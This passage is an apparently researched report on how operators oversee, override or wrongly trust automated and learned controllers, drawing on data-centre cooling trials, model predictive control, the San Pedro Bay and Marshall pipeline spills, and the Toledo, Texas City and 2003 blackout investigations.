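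Researchers disagree about whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it as a deployed example, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out unless a public primary source shows it was more than predictive control. The classification makes little difference to the operators, because in either case a network predicts the results of many possible actions and the computer carries out the best one.

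### Writing the limits in advance

In Google's second arrangement, operators applied their judgment to the limits rather than to each setting. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows how difficult it is to write such limits. The researchers work for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building controls, so this is also a company account, but they are unusually frank about what went wrong. They put a learned controller in charge of the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

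The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the measurements that followed. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, which no one had asked them to do before. Some limits conflicted, at times leaving the controller with no permitted action.

Engineers also compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the ordinary rule-based controller. Several times, they found that the learned controller would have taken the same action as the ordinary one, but its limits prevented it. They then relaxed the limits. In these cases, written rules acting on behalf of people had wrongly rejected the learned controller's choices. These findings are the closest any of the cases here come to published evidence on whether rejections were right, and the team made them only because it had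 a second controller for comparison.

The comparison also made the savings more believable. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Alternating also kept the fallback in working order, since it ran the site every other day. An operator could alternate with manual control in the same way, though this would use some extra steam.

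Operators would probably have missed one early fault no matter how many recommendations they approved, because the settings and the predicted energy use would both have looked reasonable. The team first trained its model on records from the rule-based controller, which nearly always made the same choices, so the model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load and often ignored the settings it was supposed to choose. Its predictions were still accurate on the old data. Engineers caught the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the chilled-water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as it should.

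Operators could also reject good settings for understandable reasons. The learned controller sometimes cooled the water in the cooling towers more than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but let the chillers run more efficiently. If the towers draw 10 kW more and the chillers 25 kW less, the plant saves 15 kW, but an operator who looks at the towers first will think the setting wastes power and want to reject it.

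### Advice that stays advice

Power stations have used learned optimizers that permanently require the operator's approval. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues described DeepThermal, which recommends settings for burning coal more efficiently. They trained it entirely on past records, because trial and error on a working boiler is dangerous, and reported its use in four large coal-fired plants in China. Their live tests lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours each, which is long enough to see a change in combustion but provides little evidence of how operators treat the advice after a year.

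Vistra, an American power company, worked with the consultancy McKinsey on a neural network that advises operators on heat rate, the fuel a plant burns per unit of electricity. McKinsey published its account in 2022, so the source is again a supplier. The advice came every 30 minutes, or 24 times in a twelve-hour shift, which leaves operators time to examine each recommendation properly.

| System | What people do | Pace | Fallback | Reported result |
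|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, manual-entry phase | Review and type in each setting | Probably every 15 minutes | The operator's own setting | Move to closed loop after six months |
| ENEOS, closed loop | Watch, and stop it if necessary | Continuous | Adjusting the valves by hand | 40% less of the steam used to hold the level |
| Google, 2016 | Vet and carry out recommendations | Each recommendation | Existing settings | Up to 40% less cooling energy |
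| Google, 2018 | Define limits, and exit if necessary | New actions every 5 minutes | The site's ordinary rules | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| Two commercial buildings | Define limits with engineers | New actions every 5 minutes | Rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy |
| DeepThermal | Apply recommended settings | Tests of 1 to 1.5 hours | Existing settings | More efficient combustion |
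| Vistra | Accept or decline advice | Every 30 minutes | Existing settings | About 2% better efficiency at the first plant |

More time doesn't make bad advice easier to recognise. Operator approval in these plants may be better at protecting the boiler than at preventing wasted fuel. A heat rate that is 1% worse is hard to notice while the load and the weather are changing, so an operator could unknowingly accept wasteful advice for weeks. Advice that endangered the equipment would be easier to catch, because temperatures and pressures would move towards limits that already have alarms.

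A newer project in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, moves toward automated decisions. In June 2026 Honeywell announced Experion Cognition, a control platform it had demonstrated in a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) describes both recommendations and automated decisions, with AI agents acting on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. It calls the benefits only "potential". Seven months earlier, Honeywell's pilot at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, had the more modest aim of helping operators make timely decisions, according to *AI-assisted control room pilot* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025).

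ENEOS's controller handled one column and two valves in normal operation. Abnormal situations are much harder to control, with less training data and less time for anyone to object. Honeywell also expects the agents to let each operator cover more of the plant and to let less experienced operators run it with a veteran's knowledge. Veterans are in short supply, and good advice would help a novice. But a novice responsible for a larger area is also less likely to notice when an agent's assessment is wrong, and would struggle to take over if the agent stopped. Borouge's trial will be more informative if it records how often operators reversed an agent's decision and what happened next.

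### Why operators switch MPC off

Operators have been overriding conventional MPC for decades. The evidence comes mostly from consultants, vendors and plant engineers, but it covers far more sites than the evidence on learned systems. Operators struggle to understand MPC, and they would likely struggle more with a neural network.

Plants differ in how much they let MPC do. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes operators who check the output of MPC and optimizers and then implement it themselves. Most practitioners describe closed-loop control that can be switched off, and often is. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older article, cites average uptimes of 86% in a survey reported by Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. It adds that the value of MPC and optimizers commonly falls to half its original level within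 three years.

Operators are sometimes plainly right to switch the optimizer off. Krebsbach and Musliner spent more than a week formally observing operations on visits to more than five refineries, and found that operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations because its assumptions no longer held. The control was either fully on or fully off, so the operator went from taking no part in a group of decisions to making all of them. By then the optimizer had pushed the unit close to its limits, where conditions deteriorate quickly.

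They also describe an operator's problem with a much simpler controller, on a unit that cracks heavy oil with hot catalyst. If a blower fails and the unit loses half its air, the temperature falls. The control loop then adds catalyst, which is the wrong response when air is short and makes the temperature fall further. The plant's official procedure was to enter a falsely low target temperature so that the controller would leave the catalyst alone. This required operators to predict the controller's reaction as well as the plant's. They can do that with a loop that follows one temperature, but hardly with a neural network that reads fifty sensors.

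At other times operators reject a correct move because it looks like a mistake. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. The model predictive controller then lets the first reading fall below target because this brings the second closer to its target. To someone used to separate control loops, the controller seems to have overreacted.

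Forbes and colleagues, who include engineers from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, see two possible outcomes when operators lose confidence. Some operators switch the MPC off whenever they don't understand it, perhaps for the rest of the shift. Others hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for whatever goes wrong. A plant with both kinds of operator might report ordinary uptime even though some reject correct outputs and others accept wrong ones. This is the judgment of experienced practitioners, who don't measure how common either habit is.

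Operators' screens make the controller harder to understand. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the operator's task and found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. Elnawawi (2020), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, still described dense tables. The MPC on one unit at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada, had 44 inputs and 64 controlled variables. A table of every input's effect on every variable has 2,816 cells. Many are zero, but an operator who wants to know why the controller just cut a flow may have to trace the reason through several nonzero cells.

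Operators can also disable MPC without switching it off. Engineers set hard limits on each variable, and operators can set tighter ones within them. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, recalls a refinery that had abandoned a large optimizer. Over time, its operators had narrowed the limits on almost every flow, temperature and pressure until the optimizer could not move anything. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

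If a column has two main adjustments and the operator cuts each to a tenth of its range, the model predictive controller (MPC) can use only 1% of the original area. The plant's records would still show 100% uptime. High uptime can therefore hide almost complete rejection by the operator, just as a 98% acceptance rate can hide the fact that nobody is checking.

Boder thinks operators often have good reasons for switching the optimizer off. The engineers may have left out a limit that matters to operations, or the model may have drifted as feed rates changed. But some operators missed the training because they were on leave, and some simply prefer to run the unit themselves. An uptime of 77% reflects all of these cases, as well as every upset in which switching off was right.

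The trade press tends to treat the off switch as an obstacle to adoption. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), discussing closed-loop AI in refineries, advises companies to build the deepest trust with operations staff, because they can turn the technology off. More trust helps if operators have been rejecting good settings, but it does harm if they have been catching bad ones. A company can't know which is happening until someone has looked into the rejections.

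Operators may not find out about their mistakes either. Krebsbach and Musliner watched operators depart from written procedures, for example by closing a valve in two large steps when the procedure called for half an hour of small ones. The unit could then take hours to settle. A trainer who had recorded such mistakes said he would not raise them with the operators for fear of offending them. An operator who wrongly overrides an optimizer at such a plant may go on doing it for years.

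A few sites lock most of the limits and leave operators with the on/off switch and a handful of essential settings. Boder sees a drawback in this, because good operators lose some of their freedom to think about which limits matter. But an operator who dislikes what the controller is doing has to switch it off openly, and the engineers have to deal with the reason. If they also check each switch-off against what the process did afterwards, they can begin to measure an override rate.

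## Pipeline spills in which controllers discounted leak alarms

An operator who wrongly switches off an optimizer usually wastes some fuel. An oil pipeline controller, the person at the console, can do much more harm by dismissing a true leak alarm and continuing to pump. Investigators have reconstructed two spills in which this happened, almost minute by minute. They don't describe either pipeline's leak detection as machine learning, so the cases are better evidence of how people treat alarms than of how well learned models find leaks.

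### How the leak alarm worked

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude oil 17 miles from Platform Elly, off the California coast, to a pump station in Long Beach. Beta Offshore ran it from a control room on the platform. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipe in a storm, and nobody told Beta. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), the damage grew into a crack that opened almost nine months later.

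Beta's leak detection system compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. At each scan it calculated roughly

imbalance = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in oil held in the line and the shore tank

and used changes in pressure and temperature to correct the result. Suppose that 100 barrels go in, 97 come out and the line holds one more than before. Two barrels are missing. That could be a meter error in a single scan, but random errors mostly cancel over time while a leak keeps adding to the total. The system raised an alarm if the imbalance passed a short-term or long-term limit and a second check, which NTSB calls a pattern recognition test, also indicated a leak.

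The controllers' screens also showed "lambdas", which are percentages of variation in flow and pressure that rise as a leak becomes more likely. An estimate of the leak's location was shown too, based on only two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to Beta's own spill plan, this estimate could be accurate to within 5% of the distance between the meters, or nearly a mile, but only for leaks of more than a fifth of the flow. The error grew rapidly for smaller leaks.

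### San Pedro Bay, October 2021

On 1 October a tank that separates water from the oil malfunctioned, and the water content of the mixture in the pipeline rose from about 0.5% to about 50%. The crew fixed the problem at around 16:00. Ten minutes later the first leak alarm sounded, showing the location as "Mile 0", the platform itself. The two controllers left one pump running for an hour, saw the lambdas rise, stopped the pump to let the line settle, and then restarted it.

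| Leak alarm | Minutes since restart | Pump off | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | – | 17:10 | Let the line settle |
| 17:52 | 12 | 17:53 | Looked for a leak on the platform |
| 19:15 | 12 | 19:42 | Called in a superintendent, who rebooted the leak detection system |
| 20:39 | 10 | 20:43 | Switched to another flow meter |
| 21:23 | 11 | 21:24 | Found no fault in meters or valves |
| 22:01 | 17 | 22:33 | Waited, then tried again |
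| 23:30 | 15 | About 02:20 | Compared the flow meters by hand, then sent a boat |
| 05:28 | 17 | 06:04 | Sent the boat again in daylight |

At 08:09 the boat's crew saw a sheen a mile and a half long. The pipeline had released an estimated 588 barrels, and the damage, including clean-up, came to about $160 million. The controllers pumped for about seven of the fourteen hours after the first alarm, based on the times in the table. The NTSB counts each burst of alarms as one. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration), counted each signal and got 83.

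The controllers had reasons to think the alarms were false. The radio link between the platform and the shore often dropped out, and the dropouts set off six communication-loss alarms in one two-hour period that day. The dayshift controller thought the first leak alarm was another communication problem and told investigators, "It didn't really dawn on me that it was actually a leak". The NTSB later reviewed the alarm data and found no correlation between the communication losses and the leak alarms.

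The water was a more plausible explanation, because it had upset the line just before the first alarm, and the controllers used it to explain strange readings all night. The wrong location perhaps did the most harm, because a worker checked Mile 0 and correctly saw no oil there, which strengthened the belief that there was no leak anywhere.

Most of the controllers' tests could not distinguish a leak from a false alarm. Each restart brought a new alarm within 10 to 17 minutes, as a leak would. But readings at the two ends of the line also diverge for a few minutes after any restart, because the oil takes time to start moving at the far end, so the controllers could still believe the alarms were false. Comparing the meters by hand was a better test. Over two hours, it showed 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing. Beta's written criterion for this test was a 5% difference over an hour, which a loss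 of 20 barrels would meet only if the line was carrying 400 barrels an hour or less. The controllers sent out a boat, whose crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights. At 05:10 the crew reported finding nothing, and a minute later the pump was running again.

People on shore had better evidence. A ship's crew had reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30, and a government satellite analyst had spotted a possible slick by 18:58. Nobody passed either report to Beta, because the source of the oil was not yet known.

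### Judgment where the rule required compliance

Beta's emergency procedure stated in bold red letters that controllers must shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the leak detection system indicated one. The procedure then required them to isolate the line by closing valves at three locations. The controllers stopped the pumps eight times but did not isolate the line during the night.

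The controllers did almost the reverse of approving everything by habit. They examined the alarms for hours and had the authority to shut the pipeline down, which was a safe alternative. But they were using their judgment to decide whether to stop, which the company's procedure had already settled. PHMSA estimated that only about 34 barrels had escaped five minutes after the first alarm, so following the procedure would probably have kept most of the oil out of the sea. If that had avoided even half the damage, the saving would have paid for 1,600 needless shutdowns at $50,000 each, the cost assumed in the earlier pipeline example.

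Eight alarms also gave much less protection than eight independent chances to catch the leak, because the controllers settled on an explanation after the first alarm and each later one seemed to be another instance of the same malfunction. If the responses had been independent, all eight would fail only once in 100 million times at HSE's planning figure of one failure in ten.

The NTSB attributed the failure mainly to inadequate training. The controllers had no formal training on the leak detection system and did not practise on a simulator. The company had a course on computational leak detection but considered it relevant only to people who maintained the software. The dayshift controller had slept only about two hours the night before. The NTSB thought that fatigue had probably affected him but that it did not explain the mistake, partly because a colleague with 43 years in offshore production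 had agreed with him about the alarms.

Better training would presumably have helped, but it might not have been enough. Controllers at another company had practised responding to leaks on a simulator every year, and they still restarted a ruptured pipeline twice.

### Marshall, July 2010

The NTSB also investigated a spill from Line 6B, a pipeline across Michigan that the Canadian company Enbridge ran from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. Enbridge's leak detection software calculated the expected flow and pressure from a hydraulic model of the pipeline, including its diameter, valves and elevations, and compared them with the measurements. The method resembles anomaly detection, except that engineers built the model from physics instead of training it on data. A specialist analyst interpreted the alarms for the controllers.

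At 17:58 on 25 July, while a controller was finishing a planned shutdown, the pipe ruptured near the town of Marshall. Three pressure and equipment alarms appeared almost at once, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. The analyst attributed the leak alarm to column separation, in which the pressure in part of a pipeline falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. A rupture looks similar on the screen because escaping oil also leaves a gap. Controllers can close a vapour gap by pumping in more oil, but doing so during a leak makes the spill worse.

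The leak alarm cleared within minutes because the flow had stopped. These alarms cleared after any shutdown, but the controllers took this as a sign that all was well.

The shift changed at around 20:00. Enbridge required outgoing staff to pass on certain information but not to keep a written record. Nobody told the incoming controller about the alarms, and one of the incoming shift leads, who supported the controllers, didn't hear about the shutdown or the planned restart. The new shift took over a pipeline with no pressure at Marshall and did not know how suddenly the pressure had dropped.

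The new controller restarted Line 6B at 04:04, and a leak alarm appeared within eight minutes. Pumping continued for an hour at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The controller told a colleague there that either the line had drained during the shutdown or else "I'm leaking". The analyst told the supervisor that the alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the diagnosis of column separation rested largely on the same software.

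The supervisor approved another attempt, which lasted from 07:20 to 07:52. It set off more alarms and produced almost no pressure beyond Marshall. "Something about this feels wrong," the controller said afterwards. The terminal operator also suggested there might be a leak, but the analyst dismissed the idea.

On the third shift, a controller checked the records and found the sudden pressure drop. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think it was necessary, because nobody had phoned to report oil, and had no objection to the control room restarting the line. But residents had been calling the emergency number about a strong smell since 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a natural gas leak and found none, and nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called to report oil in a creek, and a minute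 later the control room began closing valves.

By then, 843,444 gallons (about 20,000 barrels) had escaped. Enbridge had pumped 81% of that into the line during the two restarts. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its report.

### More people, less doubt

The night controller suspected a leak and had the authority to shut the line down at any time, but colleagues made it harder to act on the suspicion. The analyst's job was only to say whether the software was working properly, yet the controller, shift lead and supervisor all came to treat the analyst's explanation as the decision. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's de facto leader. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, although here the team deferred to a person's reading of an automated system rather than to the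 alarm itself.

The staff could have tested the column separation explanation from their desks. Column separation usually occurs at high points, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The night analyst told investigators that it accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift. That figure covered Enbridge's whole network, where the staff's habit of assuming column separation was reasonable. But on Line 6B, the control room had blamed it for only three alarms in the previous year or so, none of them near Marshall.

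Enbridge also required controllers to shut the line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company had adopted this rule after a spill in 1991, when controllers had also blamed column separation and faulty instruments and had kept pumping for more than an hour. By the time of the Marshall spill in 2010, staff were used to exceeding the limit, and that night a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time. A shutdown rule is therefore weak protection if most of the shutdowns it requires turn out to be unnecessary.

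The yearly simulator sessions covered both leaks and column separation, but the simulator didn't reproduce the leak detection alarms. Controllers practised recognising a leak from pressure readings but never had to decide whether an alarm was correct.

Machine learning would not remove these problems. During the first restart, Enbridge's model still had the wrong settings for a pumping station that engineers had closed off for an inspection, and this added false signs of column separation. A learned detector could make the same mistake if it had not been trained on data with the station closed. At San Pedro Bay, a detector trained on oil with 0.5% water would have had no training data for the mixture in the pipeline, so controllers would have had even more reason to guess that the water was causing the alarms.

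Controllers had no persistent alarm to discount when Line 901 ruptured in California in 2015. An operator dealing with another problem had disabled the leak detection system, Claims Journal (2016) reports. A low-pressure alarm sounded but quickly reset when the pressure rose just above its 200 psi limit, and it stayed silent while oil poured out at that slightly higher pressure.

In November 2023, more than a decade after the Marshall report became public, an underwater pipeline off Louisiana released about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil, according to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the controller noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into the shift, but the company did not shut the line down for nearly 13 hours.

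### How often dismissing an alarm is right

Accident reports can't show how often controllers are right to discount an alarm, because investigators arrive only after a spill. Nobody writes a report when a controller dismisses a false alarm, and if a controller acts on a true alarm at once, the spill may be too small to prompt a national investigation.

The Marshall case suggests how common false alarms might be. In 2010, Enbridge's controllers called the analysts about leak alarms between 1.6 and 4.2 times per twelve-hour shift on average, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. Even if ten of those calls a year had concerned real leaks, dismissing all of them would have been right more than 99% of the time. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimated that 99 in 100 alarms are false. His estimate is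 in the same range as the earlier calculation, in which one alarm in 275 was real.

Two cases are also too few to separate the causes. At San Pedro Bay, the water, the radio failures, the wrong location on the screen and the lack of training were all present at once. Controllers might have shut the line down if the screen had shown the right mile, or they might still have blamed the water.

Companies are better placed to find out how often controllers override true and false leak alarms. Beta's procedures required staff to identify, record and analyse false alarms every month. A company could calculate both rates from a log of every leak alarm, the controller's response and whether there was a leak.

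### Who finds leaks first

National statistics count spills rather than alarms. InsideClimate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology* analysed federal data from 2002 to July 2012 and found that remote sensors detected 5% of pipeline spills, members of the public reported 22%, and company employees at the scene reported 62%.

*Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) examined incidents from January 2010 to July 2012 for PHMSA. Control rooms identified 17% of leaks from hazardous liquid pipelines, 16% from gas transmission lines and less than 1% from the local pipes that deliver gas to homes and businesses, according to *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A commenter in PHMSA's *Final Summary of Comments and Responses Leak Detection Draft Report* cites figures from the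 draft for leaks identified through SCADA data, which were 28% for liquids and 15% for gas transmission.

These percentages probably differ partly because "remote sensors", "control rooms" and "SCADA" overlap but don't mean the same thing. The data behind the newest one end in July 2012, so they are weak evidence about current equipment. The percentages also count a small drip at a pumping station the same as a rupture. An employee standing next to a drip will find it long before a meter detects it, so a low share for leak detection systems doesn't mean they miss 80% or 95% of the oil.

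More recent figures could come from the accident forms that companies file. On the PHMSA (2023) form, the company selects what first indicated the failure, and the options include the leak detection system, SCADA information, the controller and the public. Because the company may choose only one, the form doesn't separate whether an alarm sounded from whether anyone believed it, which is the distinction that matters most for oversight. At San Pedro Bay the leak detection system indicated a leak at 16:10, but no one was convinced until a boat crew persuaded them sixteen hours later. If the company selected the leak detection system, the case would count as a success for the technology, and if it selected an option for the boat, the entry would not show that an alarm had sounded.

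### Whether learned detectors reduce false alarms

If false alarms lead controllers to ignore true ones, a detector that produces fewer false alarms could help more than another rule. Recent studies are somewhat encouraging, but they used recorded data and did not test what happens in a control room.

The closest study to pipeline work is *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026), which covers lines that carry gas and liquid together. The researchers took a learned detector with a near-perfect published record and retested it on operating conditions it had not seen before. It raised a false alarm in 34.1% of the stretches of data without a leak and missed 10.2% of the leaks. At one judgment an hour, that would be about eight false alarms a day on a line with no leak. A neural network cut the false-alarm rate to 16.4%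 with similar overall accuracy, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference. The researchers warn that none of these rates can be applied to a working pipeline without a field study designed for its conditions.

Satellite monitoring has more encouraging results. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH₄ point sources*, a 2025 paper on finding methane leaks from space, compared learned models with a conventional method on 200 satellite images. False alarms fell by about 93%, from more than 79,000 to about 5,600, and the learned model was still among the best of those tested at finding leaks. But that leaves about 28 false alarms per image. The task is also quite different from a pipeline controller's, because an analyst studying a methane image doesn't have to decide within minutes whether to stop a pipeline.

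A useful field trial would run a machine-learning leak detector alongside the existing one on the same pipeline, through startups, shutdowns and changes in the type of oil. Leaks are rare, so the company could simulate them by drawing off oil through a valve without telling the controllers. It would need to record both the alarms and how the controllers responded, since a detector that halves the false alarms may still leave so many that they keep dismissing alarms.

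After the spill, Beta installed a new leak detection system designed for its own crude oil, mainly to locate leaks more accurately, and had the supplier train the crews. It also spent about $180,000 on the communication network. Its parent company, Amplify, says this has significantly reduced lost connections and the alarms they caused. That repair required no machine learning, and it removed one excuse for ignoring leak alarms among controllers who had learned to blame the radio link.

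## Refinery and power grid accidents, and what incident records say about machine learning

The pipeline controllers at San Pedro Bay and Marshall saw their leak alarms, discussed them and explained them away. Operators in refineries and power grids have had different problems. Some had far too many alarms to read, some trusted a wrong number because it looked right, and some received no alarms because the alarm software had stopped. Official investigations describe four such accidents between 1994 and 2022, none of which was a failure of machine learning. These accidents show the conditions in which an operator might have to catch a learned model's mistake, but not how often such models make mistakes.

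### A few seconds for each alarm

An explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to HSE, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, so if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

Reading faster would not have been enough, because some of the information on the operators' screens was wrong. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated it was open, so material could not leave by that route. The graphics also lacked an overview of the process, which might have helped the operators notice that the readings were inconsistent. HSE criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

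### Twelve hours of alarms at Toledo

A single operator normally staffed one of the consoles at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On 20 September 2022, that console received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., or about one every 12 seconds, according to a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

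The trouble began the evening before, in a drum that separates water from naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. Engineers had replaced one of the drum's level instruments that summer, and nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha at a reading of 69% instead of 100%. The water that spilled over upset the equipment downstream until relief valves opened. One valve shook its pipework so hard that a drain line broke off at 8:12 a.m. and released naphtha. The crew shut that unit down but kept the main crude oil column running. The column stayed unstable, and its high-pressure alarm was on continuously for about eight hours.

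In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed stopping the feed to the column or shutting the column down, and decided against both for the time being. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard about either option.

At about 5:40 p.m. the naphtha drum's level jumped from 47% to 89% within five minutes. An operator at the console opened a valve to send the excess naphtha to a gas plant that was supposed to be bypassed. The night shift didn't know that the day shift had closed an outlet there. The naphtha filled a tower and overflowed into the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and normally holds only gas.

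The fuel gas drum's level alarm appeared at 6:10 p.m., in the colour for high priority. It was one of 55 alarms on the console before an operator radioed the crew outside, at 6:16 or 6:17 (CSB gives both times). A delay of six or seven minutes is not extreme, and a log would show that the operator responded. But the refinery had no written procedure for a high level in this drum. The operator told the crew to drain it as fast as they could, while naphtha kept arriving through the valve opened at 5:41.

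Two of the crew, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, began releasing naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m. and killed them both. At 7:04, a board operator worked out where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

The console had also become misleading. When the crew opened a small valve at one of the drum's level instruments, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum were empty. Seven minutes before the fire, a nearby gas detector reached 100% of the lower flammable limit. The reading was visible on the system, but a configuration error had disabled the detector's alarm in the control room.

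BP had counted the drum alarm and the operator's response as a safeguard. HSE's one-in-ten failure rate applies only when operators have a defined response and enough time to carry it out, and the Toledo operators had neither. If a learned model had recommended a new setting at 6:10 p.m., the recommendation would have competed with those 55 alarms for the operator's attention, so the operator's approval would have provided very little oversight.

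The refinery's alarm policy had relied on a single measure averaged over a month, which can hide a day like this one. Spread over 30 days, 3,712 alarms raise the average by less than one alarm per ten minutes. According to the CSB, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly.

### A level that fell while the tower filled

At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the main problem was a believable number. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares its readings with the levels that investigators calculated afterwards:

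| Time | Level on the screen | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

Liquid reached the top, overflowed and erupted from a vent stack. The explosions at 1:20 p.m. killed 15 people and injured 180.

The reading fell because liquid had completely covered the transmitter, whose output then depended on the liquid's density rather than its depth. The liquid became less dense as the furnace heated it. The board operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false trend looked like a startup going well.

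Two alarms should have contradicted the level reading. One sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion more than ten hours later. The other, a separate switch set slightly higher, never sounded. Operators did not know what level should trigger it, so they had no reason to find its silence odd, and the board operator took the silence as a sign that the reading was right. The outdoor sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years.

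Operators had also become used to exceeding the limit of the high-level alarm that worked. The tower's level went above that limit 65 times in 19 startups over five years, including the fatal one. Operators deliberately overfilled the tower because losing the level could damage the furnace. That risk was real, but they ignored the risk of overfilling, and until 2005 nothing had happened to correct their judgment.

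The operator could have found the error by subtraction. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Even the 4,100 was wrong, since CSB thinks nothing was leaving. But the displayed figures alone give

(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 ≈ 660 barrels an hour

of liquid accumulating in a tower whose level was supposedly falling. The screen in use showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in, and the startup procedure did not tell the operator to calculate the balance.

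A soft sensor working outside its training conditions could show an equally believable number. An anomaly detector might have flagged the mismatch between flow and level, but only with suitable training data. In 15 of the 19 startups the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and managers treated none of the earlier startups as abnormal. A detector trained on those records could have classified an overfilled tower as normal.

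### Alarm software that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without any warning on the operators' screens. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the start of the failure as 2:14 p.m. IT World Canada reports that the software was malfunctioning by 2:40, the main server failed a minute later and the backup failed at 2:54. When the first power line failed at 3:05, the operators received no alarm. Staff became aware of the problem at 3:42, when the lights in their control centre flickered.

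By the official start of the blackout, the operators had gone almost an hour and a half without working alarms. The blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The final report lists the silent alarm failure among the direct causes (The Register, 2004).

Operators can detect a dead alarm system from its silence only if they normally get a lot of alarms. Suppose alarms arrive at random, one every five minutes on average. The chance of half an hour without any is

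e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, or about 1 in 400

and an operator might well become suspicious. If engineers improve the system until it gives one alarm an hour, the chance of a quiet half-hour is 61%, and silence says almost nothing. Bainbridge would have recognised the irony, because the better alarm system makes its own failure harder to notice.

Learned detectors have the same weakness, plus a few of their own. A detector shows no alarm if it has crashed, if its input has frozen at a normal value, or if it has adapted to a fault, as some did in the tests by Shi and colleagues. A regular signal that the program is running would reveal the crash but not the other two problems. To find those, engineers would have to periodically feed the detector a known fault and check that it responds.

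Investigators also disagreed about what counts as a cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, traces the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do. NERC rejected the idea that events such as "the alarm processor failed" caused it. This approach is a reasonable way to prevent another blackout, because people can be trained and organisations can change their rules. But an investigator who applied it to a learned controller might list poor testing and poor supervision as the causes and omit the model.

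### Looking for a learned model among the causes

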